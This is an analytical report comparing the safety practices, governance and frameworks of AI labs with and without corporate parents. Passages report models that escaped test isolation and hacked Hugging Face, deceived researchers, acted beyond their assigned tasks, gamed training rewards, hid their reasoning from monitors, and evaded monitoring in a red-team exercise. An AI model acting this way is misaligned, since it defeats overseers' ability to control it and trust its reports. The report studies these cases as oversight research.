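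In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was exceptionally good at finding security flaws. Anthropic let selected organisations use it to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had anything similar, and said it did not plan to offer that version to everyone. Anthropic later cited the programme in its share prospectus as an example of limiting a model for safety, according to a Reuters article carried by Ya Libnan, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

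OpenAI faced a similar decision that August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its next model, GPT-6 Astra. It expanded its safety tests and stopped internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. Other OpenAI models had recently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI did not learn of it for a week. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training new models for two weeks after the hack, which also delayed Astra.

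OpenAI released Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying customers within days. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that only a small group of trusted testers would get the model's most powerful cyber capabilities. In its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI says it introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had criticised the company for assessing internal use too late.

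Later that month OpenAI cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*). The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had tried to deceive researchers in tests and had done things outside its assigned tasks (summarised in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*).

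An agent that misleads its users and ignores instructions is also a bad product, so safety and quality are as hard to separate here as they were with LaMDA. OpenAI's customers also already had a strong new model, GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. Still, OpenAI gave up a major launch about a month beforehand because of its own test results, and there is no report that any subsidiary lab has done the same.

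| Model | What the lab withheld | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | The full model, while smaller versions came out in steps | Almost nine months | Fake news, spam and abuse |
| First Claude (Anthropic, 2022) | The whole model | About a year | Speeding up AI progress |
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) | Access for the general public | No end date | Skill at finding security flaws |
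| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | The whole model, then its strongest cyber capabilities | Some weeks for the model; no end date for those capabilities | Possible "critical" cyber capabilities |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | The whole model | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November | Failure to meet safety standards |

The difference between labs with and without a parent is smaller for recent models than for early ones. Google restricted Gemini 4 Carbon for 13 days in October 2026, for much the same reason that OpenAI restricted Astra. By then, all of these companies had seen what models could do to computer networks, and the US government was watching them.

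### ChatGPT and GPT-4o

In mid-November 2022, OpenAI's managers told staff to prepare a chatbot quickly, and ChatGPT came out 13 days later, according to Roose's New York Times article *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (2023). Executives feared that a competitor would launch a chatbot before OpenAI's stronger model, GPT-4, was ready. Hao and Warzel (2023), in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, report that the competitor rumoured inside the company was Anthropic. If so, Claude helped to start a race even though Anthropic was holding it back to avoid one.

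OpenAI's nonprofit board had legal control of the company and was supposed to put its mission before its profits. But Helen Toner, then a member, said in 2024 that the board first learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter. Toner had lost her seat after a dispute with Sam Altman, so she isn't a neutral witness. In OpenAI's defence, developers could already use very similar models, and few people at the company expected a chat window to make so much difference. OpenAI also spent months testing GPT-4, which it finished training in August 2022 and did not release until March 2023.

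The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is clearer evidence of haste because OpenAI knew it was a major product. Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski of the Washington Post reported that July that OpenAI had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week. Staff received invitations to the launch party before the tests had begun. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the Post. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

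The Wall Street Journal later put the testing time at nine days and reported that safety staff had worked 20-hour days. Executives wanted to launch before Google's annual conference, and they did so by one day. According to the Journal's sources, a later analysis found that GPT-4o was more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. In its safety report that August, OpenAI rated the model's persuasiveness a borderline "medium", and its safety framework permitted the release of models up to that level. By OpenAI's published account, then, its rules allowed the release. But staff had to meet a deadline set for marketing reasons, without knowing in advance whether the test results would be acceptable.

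By the end of 2025 OpenAI was itself defending a popular product. On 1 December Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff because Google's Gemini 3 threatened ChatGPT. Goldman (2025) reports in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* that Altman moved resources into improving ChatGPT and promised a new reasoning model the following week. A model that close to release must have been nearly finished, so the memo can't have shortened its development by much.

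Altman also postponed OpenAI's advertising plans, which suggests he was more worried about losing users than about immediate income. There is no report that he moved staff off safety work or lowered a standard for release, both of which Google did in its own code red. The 2025 memo shows that an independent lab faces the same pressure as a subsidiary when a rival catches up, but it is weaker evidence of carelessness than GPT-4o.

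### Who pays for a delay

Alphabet covered DeepMind's losses for years, but OpenAI and Anthropic have to pay for any delay out of sales, savings or new investment. Goldman reports that when OpenAI declared its code red, it was spending more than it earned, hoped to raise another $100 billion, and needed more subscribers to satisfy its investors.

Anthropic's accounts suggest how much a delay might cost. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin at 11%, which gives an adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion. If Anthropic held back a model for safety reasons and customers moved 15% of their spending to a competitor, quarterly revenue would fall by $2.5 billion. If costs stayed the same, the company would lose about $700 million a quarter.

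Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the share offering, enough to cover such a loss for decades. In this respect it now resembles a lab with a rich parent.

Anthropic's larger problem is its spending commitments. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report that it has committed to $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz's broader estimate of its computing commitments is about $800 billion, or roughly 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can meet those commitments only if it keeps growing very quickly, so even a delay that only slowed its growth could become expensive later. Alphabet is also spending heavily on data centres, but it can use them for search, YouTube and its cloud customers if Gemini does badly.

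Anthropic's plans also give it a strong reason to keep training models even when it could afford to stop. According to Mowshowitz, its prospectus presents AI that helps to build better AI as the core of the business, and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to build this. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has called for developers to slow down, but Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not do so alone.

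Because OpenAI and Anthropic were independent, neither faced the replacement effect when it released its first chatbot. OpenAI was therefore readier to launch in 2022, and Anthropic had one fewer reason to wait.

### A board that investors don't choose

An independent lab can give the final say to people who make no money from its products. A subsidiary can't easily do this, because its parent chooses the directors. DeepMind's founders asked for a board that Google would not control, and Google refused.

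OpenAI's nonprofit board used that kind of power on 17 November 2023, when it fired Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to resign, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Many of them also stood to make money from a planned sale of their shares. Most of the directors who had removed Altman left.

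An outside review found that trust between Altman and OpenAI's board had broken down, and according to OpenAI's summary, concerns about product safety did not cause his dismissal. The directors had a clear legal right to replace the chief executive, but they couldn't make the decision last because the staff could leave and the investors wanted him back. A board that tried to stop the release of a profitable model would probably face the same opposition.

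Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects four of the company's seven directors. The trust can also remove those four, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A single special share gives the founders a majority in most other votes. The seven founders decide by majority how to vote that share, and they can use it to elect the other three directors.

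| Group | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| The trust | Elect and remove four of seven directors, who can then replace the chief executive | Vote on most other shareholder business |
| The founders | Decide most shareholder votes and choose the other three directors | Choose the trust's four directors |
| Employees, through a special class of stock | Vote on certain limited matters | Elect directors through that stock |
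| Public shareholders | Determine the founders' vote if the founders can't agree | Outvote the founders when they do agree |
| Amazon, Google and other business partners | Own shares with the same financial rights as the public's | Vote, except where the law requires it |

Public shareholders, whom companies often blame for short-term thinking, are therefore almost powerless at Anthropic. According to the prospectus, which Lichtenberg quotes, they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. They can't force Anthropic to release a model it considers dangerous, or to withhold one. The founders' votes should also prevent Anthropic from acquiring a corporate parent against the founders' will, since a merger normally needs approval from shareholders as well as the board.

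The trust could stop a release only through its four directors. They could order the chief executive to hold the model back, and the trust could replace any director who refused. That might work for a decision that takes months, but it would be slow if Anthropic planned to launch in a week.

The trust has also not always used its power. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026), one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since May as of early October 2026. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Amodei, the chief executive, could break most ties. So for at least four months, the trust's directors could not have outvoted the shareholders' directors in a dispute over a release.

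The trustees are Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One seat was vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus. None of the trustees made a career in AI safety, and Mowshowitz describes the trust as more a body for good governance than for safety. If Anthropic's own researchers disagreed about whether a model was dangerous, the trustees would have to decide whom to believe.

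It is also unclear how secure the trust is. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the trust's designers, describes a check on the trustees by a large majority of stockholders. The required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. Fortune called this check a "kill switch" in June 2026. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees can now overrule the trust together. These same people would have built the model in question, and at OpenAI the employees sided with the chief executive.

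Anthropic's founders also have money at stake. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price of $83. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which would still leave each with about $4 billion. The pledge does not remove their incentive to keep the share price high, because strong sales of Anthropic's products would also give them more to donate.

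### The employees' doubts

On 24 November 2026, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. She had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to control in some tests.

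According to these sources, some models had learned to get around safety restrictions when this earned them a higher score in training. Some had also hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some employees thought researchers could fix the problems, others wanted the companies to use future models only internally, and others wanted them to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

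OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might slow down or hold back even if that was expensive. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

Anthropic is right that a model can do harm without being released. One of the models that hacked Hugging Face was unreleased and belonged to OpenAI. But that also makes it harder to give either company much credit for withholding a model from the public while its own staff use it to build the next one. The company would still gain much of the model's commercial value, and outsiders would know less about the danger.

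Two dozen people are a small fraction of the staff at both companies. Mills's article covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, so it also can't show that independent labs take greater risks than subsidiaries. Employees at Google DeepMind may have fewer concerns, work with weaker models, or be less willing to discuss their concerns.

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and others published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about the dangers, of weakening its safety pledges, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

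The signatories include the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Geoffrey Irving, who previously led DeepMind's work on Sparrow. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that they also include Guillaume Verdon, known for arguing that AI should develop faster. Nate Soares, who also signed, wants the development of superhuman AI to stop. People with such different views can agree that Anthropic's image is misleading but disagree about whether the company should slow down. Some signatories, such as xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, also run their own AI companies.

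The statement's introduction describes Anthropic and its rivals as running the same race, and singles out Anthropic for presenting itself as the safe company. It does not claim that Anthropic takes more risks than Google or Meta. The accusation is still serious, because a reputation for safety helped Anthropic hire researchers who might otherwise have refused to work on such models. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company's split with the safety movement that helped create it. A brand built on safety can restrain a lab only if its customers and staff leave when it breaks its promises.

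### Why the count is unreliable

Independent labs' longer list of withheld models does not show that these labs are more cautious, because companies do not report every model they hold back. Outsiders learned why Anthropic had held back the first Claude only after the company started selling it, and OpenAI has not named the unreleased model that took part in the Hugging Face hack. Google may have abandoned models over safety without telling anyone.

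Independent labs also have more to gain from talking about restraint. Anthropic hires and raises money partly on its reputation for caution, so it benefits when people hear that a model was too dangerous to release. Customers can also infer from such an announcement that the model is extremely capable. Google got no such credit for withholding LaMDA, and the decision made it look slow.

Cost can also explain a limited release. Anthropic charged organisations using Mythos Preview five times as much per token, the unit of text that models process, as it charged for its best public model at the time. A model priced that high was probably expensive to run, and Anthropic might not have had enough computing power to offer it to everyone even if it had been harmless. Its stated concern about cyberattacks was still reasonable, and both reasons may have influenced the decision.

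The same difficulty arises with products a lab never builds. According to Reuters, Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it chose not to develop image and video generators so that it could reserve computing power for research and safety. That decision spared Anthropic a scandal like the one Grok's images caused. But a company short of computing power might have skipped image generation anyway, because it could earn more by selling coding tools to businesses.

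## How do the written commitments of subsidiary and independent labs compare?

Nearly all the leading American AI developers have published a safety framework, whoever owns them. The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such documents in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have one, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. The frameworks differ in who decides on a release, what would prevent it, and how far a company may relax its rules in response to a competitor.

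| Lab | Who approves a release | Who outside management can stop it | Pause commitment | Competitor clause | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (subsidiary) | "The appropriate governance function" | Nobody named | Dropped from earlier versions | Rivals' safeguards count in judging the added risk of misuse | "Where appropriate" |
| Meta (subsidiary) | Management | Nobody; the board has no stated power over releases | Weakened | Yes, according to a reviewer | No audit procedure |
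| xAI (subsidiary) | Nobody named | Nobody named | No procedure connects a crossed threshold to a release decision | Yes, according to a reviewer | No audit body |
| OpenAI (independent) | The chief executive or someone he chooses | The board | Halt development at the highest threshold until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Yes, with three conditions | When "available and feasible" |
| Anthropic (independent) | Management, with an officer who oversees the policy | The board, most of whose directors the trust elects | Replaced in February 2026 by a promise to consider a pause | Yes, in an appendix | Outsiders review some risk reports |

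The entries for Meta and xAI are based on the judgments of the experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute. One of these experts thought every developer with a framework had kept the option to relax its rules if competitors did not follow similar ones.

The institute did not grade Microsoft or Amazon, which both published frameworks in February 2025. Microsoft left the final decision to its executive officers or their delegates, and promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. Amazon promised not to deploy a model above its thresholds without appropriate safeguards. These promises are firmer than Google's current one. But neither company was then building models as capable as Google's or OpenAI's, so either company was unlikely to have to act on its promise soon.

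### Google's unnamed approver

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets capability thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and the automation of AI research. If a model reaches one, staff add safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and write a safety case, which is an argument that the model is now safe enough. Google can release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk.

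Google does not identify this function, which could be a committee or a single executive. Google's three-sentence governance section refers to clearly defined responsibilities without defining them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a staff member at the research institute GovAI, calls the section thin because it leaves out who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree. The function may be Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, but Google does not connect the two.

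The wording has become a little vaguer. In February 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that an "appropriate corporate governance body", which would probably have several members, would review the safety case. But that rule applied only when Google made a model generally available. The current rule covers any release outside the company, although Google can skip the full assessment for a small private trial if the same unnamed function approves.

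The GovAI post also points out that the new version refers to "Google" where earlier ones referred to "Google DeepMind". This could make the promises more valuable, because Google has the power to overrule the lab and is now the one making them. But the lab no longer has its own framework to invoke against its parent. DeepMind's founders had once wanted a much stronger document of that kind.

OpenAI is much clearer about who decides. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders review the test results and recommend what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. The chief executive also appoints the group's members and chair, and he can decide without its involvement. The board can reverse his decision.

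An outsider therefore knows whom to blame if OpenAI releases a dangerous model, but not if Google does. Neither company lets its safety staff block a release. The independent labs' advantage is that investors don't control their boards. But the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI have mostly the same directors, so this advantage is probably smaller than it looks in the table.

### How rivals' safeguards count

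Google considers what other companies have released when it judges whether a model is safe enough. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. Similarly, it may accept weaker protection against theft of a model's files than it recommends, if that protection matches what other developers use for comparable models.

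Suppose a rival's unprotected model already leads to ten cyberattacks a year. The attackers have most of what they need, so a second unprotected model from Google might raise the total only to 10.5. Google could count only the extra 0.5, though its model would have led to ten attacks if it had come out first. If the rival later fixed its model, the attackers could switch to Google's and the total would stay near ten. Counting only the increase is correct on the day of release, but it can leave nobody responsible for most of the harm.

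OpenAI has a more explicit competitor clause. It may relax its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable protection. Before doing so, it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. When OpenAI introduced the clause in April 2025, Fortune (2025) noted that the company had previously said it would release nothing above "medium" risk.

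The last condition sets a minimum level of protection, which Google's text lacks, but that minimum can drop if a rival's safeguards are weak. If a rival's filters stop 80% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could go from stopping 95% to 81% and still be more protective, as long as it was satisfied that the overall risk had barely changed. A third company that promised only to do better than OpenAI's worst rival could do the same, so the least careful developer would set the standard for all three.

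OpenAI's three conditions also apply only when it formally changes its requirements. In an ordinary review, its Safety Advisory Group may consider the baseline risk from other companies' models as one of several factors, and it does not have to announce this. Google does something very similar.

Google's text is stricter than OpenAI's in one respect. Google takes rivals' safeguards into account when assessing the risk that people will misuse a model, but does not list them among its factors for judging whether a model might escape human control. OpenAI's competitor clause covers all three of its categories of danger, including AI that improves itself. Google is right to make this distinction, because a criminal who already has one hacking tool gains little from a second, but a rival's uncontrollable model does not make Google's own any safer.

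A reasonable argument for such clauses is that if a careful company withholds a model while a careless one sells something equivalent, the public is no safer and the careless company gains customers. Google writes that some of its measures would protect society only if all relevant organisations adopted similar ones. But each company judges for itself whether its rivals have been careless, at a time when it has a product to sell. The Future of Life Institute concluded that the practice encourages "a collective race to the bottom".

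Both subsidiary and independent labs have taken this freedom, although one might expect a parent with a large business to defend to want it more than an independent lab does.

### Promises to pause

Anthropic made the best-known pause commitment, which did not depend on what anyone else did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required it to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called this a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

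On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced it with version 3.0. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers describe the new position as a commitment to consider a pause, depending on competitors. Anthropic was refusing the Pentagon's terms that same week, so it was still willing to give up business for a principle. But refusing one customer is very different from stopping work on the next model while every competitor continues.

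Anthropic offered more openness in return. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by July, Anthropic publishes risk reports and has rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. The GovAI post on Google's framework recommends that Google copy both ideas. Outsiders can use a risk report to criticise a decision, but not to make Anthropic stop. A promise to pause would have mattered most when Anthropic had explained the danger and still wanted to go ahead.

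One of the institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". One reviewer found that Google DeepMind had retreated too, in effect cancelling the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. METR's earlier survey had listed conditions for halting development as a common element of these policies.

Google's current written commitments include no promise to stop development. Once a model reaches a threshold, Google must have adequate security before developing it further, but Google can decide what is adequate. It must have safeguards against misuse only if it wants to release the model outside the company.

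OpenAI kept the most definite rule. Its framework has two thresholds for each danger, "High" and "Critical". At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. A model reaches the Critical threshold for self-improvement if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row.

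In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. On 1 September 2026, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached that threshold for cyberattacks, and it began a limited release two days later. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI had only just begun a rewrite in mid-August. The company does not appear to have published the new version since.

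The rule still had some effect. Besides the two-week pause in training, OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring increases the computing power a job needs by about 20%. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, OpenAI stops the process that set it off. But the rule required a halt only until OpenAI had specified safeguards, and OpenAI decided what to specify, so it could end its own pause within weeks.

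### Models that only employees use

Google's commitments on internal use depend on the kind of danger. It does not require its safeguards against misuse when only employees have access, because it thinks background checks and limits on access are enough. If a model can greatly speed up AI research, or might be able to evade basic monitoring, Google must also assess high-risk internal uses, such as building the company's security systems and automating AI research.

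OpenAI requires protection against a model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use if the model has reached the High threshold for cyberattacks. If the model reaches the Critical threshold, the rules also cover its development. For a very dangerous model, these terms are stronger than Google's. The index's reviewers criticised OpenAI for testing too late, but they could do so partly because it was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use.

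The Hugging Face breach showed that neither framework clearly covers a model that is still being tested. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company's models were taking a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards when they got around the controls meant to isolate them. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist told reporters that monitoring was not running on the escaped model because the company had underestimated it. A model taking a test is not yet in large-scale internal use, and Google's deployment rules would not obviously have covered it either, because they exempt further development. According to eWeek, Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their models reached real organisations' systems during tests.

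OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The company has not yet shown how these will fit into the revised framework.

### The safety index

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index is the broadest comparison of the labs' safety practices. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The institute converted the letter grades into numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them.

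| Lab | Kind | Overall score | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | Independent | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Subsidiary | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | Subsidiary | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | Independent | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Subsidiary | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | Subsidiary | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | Independent, or borderline | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Independent | 0.33 | F |

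Independent labs have both the two best and the two worst sets of written commitments. They do slightly better than subsidiaries on average, but the size and even the direction of that difference depend on how one classifies a few borderline cases.

| Which labs are compared | Subsidiary average | Independent average |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 1.21 | 1.32 |
| All nine, with DeepSeek as a subsidiary | 1.06 | 1.54 |
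| All nine, with xAI as independent | 1.40 | 1.21 |
| US labs only | 1.33 | 2.47 |
| US labs only, with xAI as independent | 1.67 | 1.86 |

xAI belongs with the subsidiaries by its ownership in June 2026. But SpaceX had owned it for only four months by then, and Grok's worst failures came earlier. Moving this one company to the other group reverses the result for all nine labs, and removes most of the gap among the American ones.

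In the United States, the three subsidiaries averaged 1.33 and the two independent labs 2.47, but with only five companies, this is not strong evidence that independence helps. Even if ownership had no effect, the two independents would have a one in ten chance of taking the top two places. Outside the United States, the only subsidiary, Alibaba, scored 0.87, higher than the 0.56 average for the independents Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral.

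Subsidiaries also score higher on safety frameworks, the area closest to this comparison. When the grades are converted to numbers, the four subsidiaries average 1.35 and the five independents 1.14, mostly because three of the independents had published no framework, compared with one of the subsidiaries. Among the American labs, the independents again scored higher, with an average of 2.5 against about 1.6 for the subsidiaries.

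National differences explain a lot of this. The institute says the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation, and it gave its reviewers a separate guide to those rules. Chinese firms answer to the state on safety and have less reason to publish voluntary promises, while researchers, journalists and employees have pressed American firms for years to publish them. Comparing Anthropic with Alibaba therefore shows more about the two countries than about the effect of having a corporate parent.

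The scores also depend on the reviewers' judgment. Reviewers applied no fixed weights to the indicators within an area, and not all of them graded every area. They relied mainly on public information, so a secretive company and a careless one could get the same grade. The five companies that answered the institute's survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) took the five highest places. Companies with better practices may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers more evidence to credit, and taking part was itself one of the 37 indicators.

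Another indicator measured whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's controlling nonprofit help their scores on it, and an ordinary subsidiary can't easily match those structures. Part of any link between ownership and the scores therefore comes from the choice of indicators.

Founders' beliefs may influence both a lab's ownership and its safety practices. Anthropic's founders were already concerned about AI risk when they started the company, and they chose its structure accordingly. If they had sold it to Amazon in 2023, it might still have had one of the better safety frameworks, at least for a while. DeepMind's founders had the same concerns and sold to Google, and Google DeepMind has the highest score of any subsidiary. Founders' beliefs could therefore explain the top of the ranking at least as well as ownership does.

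The labs also copy one another. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that it borrowed from Anthropic's and Meta's policies when revising it. Because the nine companies read one another's documents, their policies provide less evidence than they would if each company had worked separately.

The most useful comparison may be between xAI before and after SpaceX took it over. xAI fell from fourth place in the winter index to seventh in the first index after the takeover. For the first time since the index began, it also failed to answer the survey. Most of the fall could be due to the many sexualised images that Grok made before the merger, and the institute added an indicator on safety incidents in this edition. But the institute sent out its survey in April, after the takeover, and there is no sign that SpaceX made xAI more open.

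### Late reports and broken promises

In its best-known lapse, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and soon let anyone use it for free, but published no safety report until 16 April. The first report was only six pages and gave few details about dangerous capabilities. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google and other companies had promised to be open about how they were managing such risks. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking that promise.

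Google first called the release experimental, as it had called Bard two years earlier, and said it would publish a report when the model became generally available. It later said that it was meeting its Seoul commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model. Both statements may be true, but outsiders could not see the test results during the weeks when people were already using Gemini.

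Independent labs did much the same that year. OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February 2025 and published its safety report 23 days later. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier. xAI, which had no parent company then, missed its own 10 May deadline for a final safety framework. It launched Grok 4 in July and published the framework and a report on the model only in late August, about six weeks later.

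Anthropic's record is better, though not perfect. In 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days later than its policy required. The delay was trivial, and the admission is encouraging. More worryingly, on 14 May 2025 Anthropic made its security standard easier to meet by no longer requiring itself to protect its models against some sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard, and kept its commitment under the narrower terms.

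Accounts conflicted in 2026 over whether OpenAI still had the staff to carry out its framework. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained.

Jennifer Wang and colleagues tried to measure adherence more systematically in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scored 16 companies' publicly known conduct against the voluntary promises they had made to the Biden administration. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. On the promise to protect models from theft, the average was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

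An independent lab came first, but the method has the same weakness as the index. A company that protects its models well but doesn't disclose it would score zero. A high score also doesn't guarantee good conduct later, since the Hugging Face breach came about a year after OpenAI topped the list.

### Letting outsiders in

Companies can be late or vague because outsiders can't check what they are doing. In late 2026 both leading independent labs began to change this. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the METR employees' reports but can't veto the reports.

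A month later OpenAI followed with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they work in a secure environment on its premises, within an agreed scope and under rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

In October, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* described three weeks of tests by outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research. The researchers found several ways for an AI agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. They also found that when the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to these runs for its most capable models. Its own staff could have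 noticed the gap, but the published report made it harder to ignore.

No public report describes a subsidiary lab giving outsiders comparable access. Google has had outside organisations assess particular models, which is valuable but doesn't let them see how the company makes decisions. Its framework allows it to involve outsiders when it thinks this appropriate, but doesn't specify what they would see. A large parent may have more to keep confidential from an inspector, since the same offices and computers also serve its search engine and cloud customers. Still, Google could keep inspectors away from those other operations.

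Google has proposed that professional auditors check every frontier developer once a year and report to a new national oversight body. They would start by checking procedures and later check whether companies met common standards. An audit of procedures can show that the appropriate governance function met and signed a form, but not necessarily that its decision was right.

The Trump administration has asked independent labs and the parents of subsidiary labs for the same things. On 29 September 2026 it announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that are not legally binding. In December Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Google, Meta and SpaceX agreed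 as parent companies, so their labs' leaders can't be the only people responsible for keeping the promises.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new model by the day they deploy it, so a delay like the one after Gemini 2.5 Pro's launch would now probably be illegal. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

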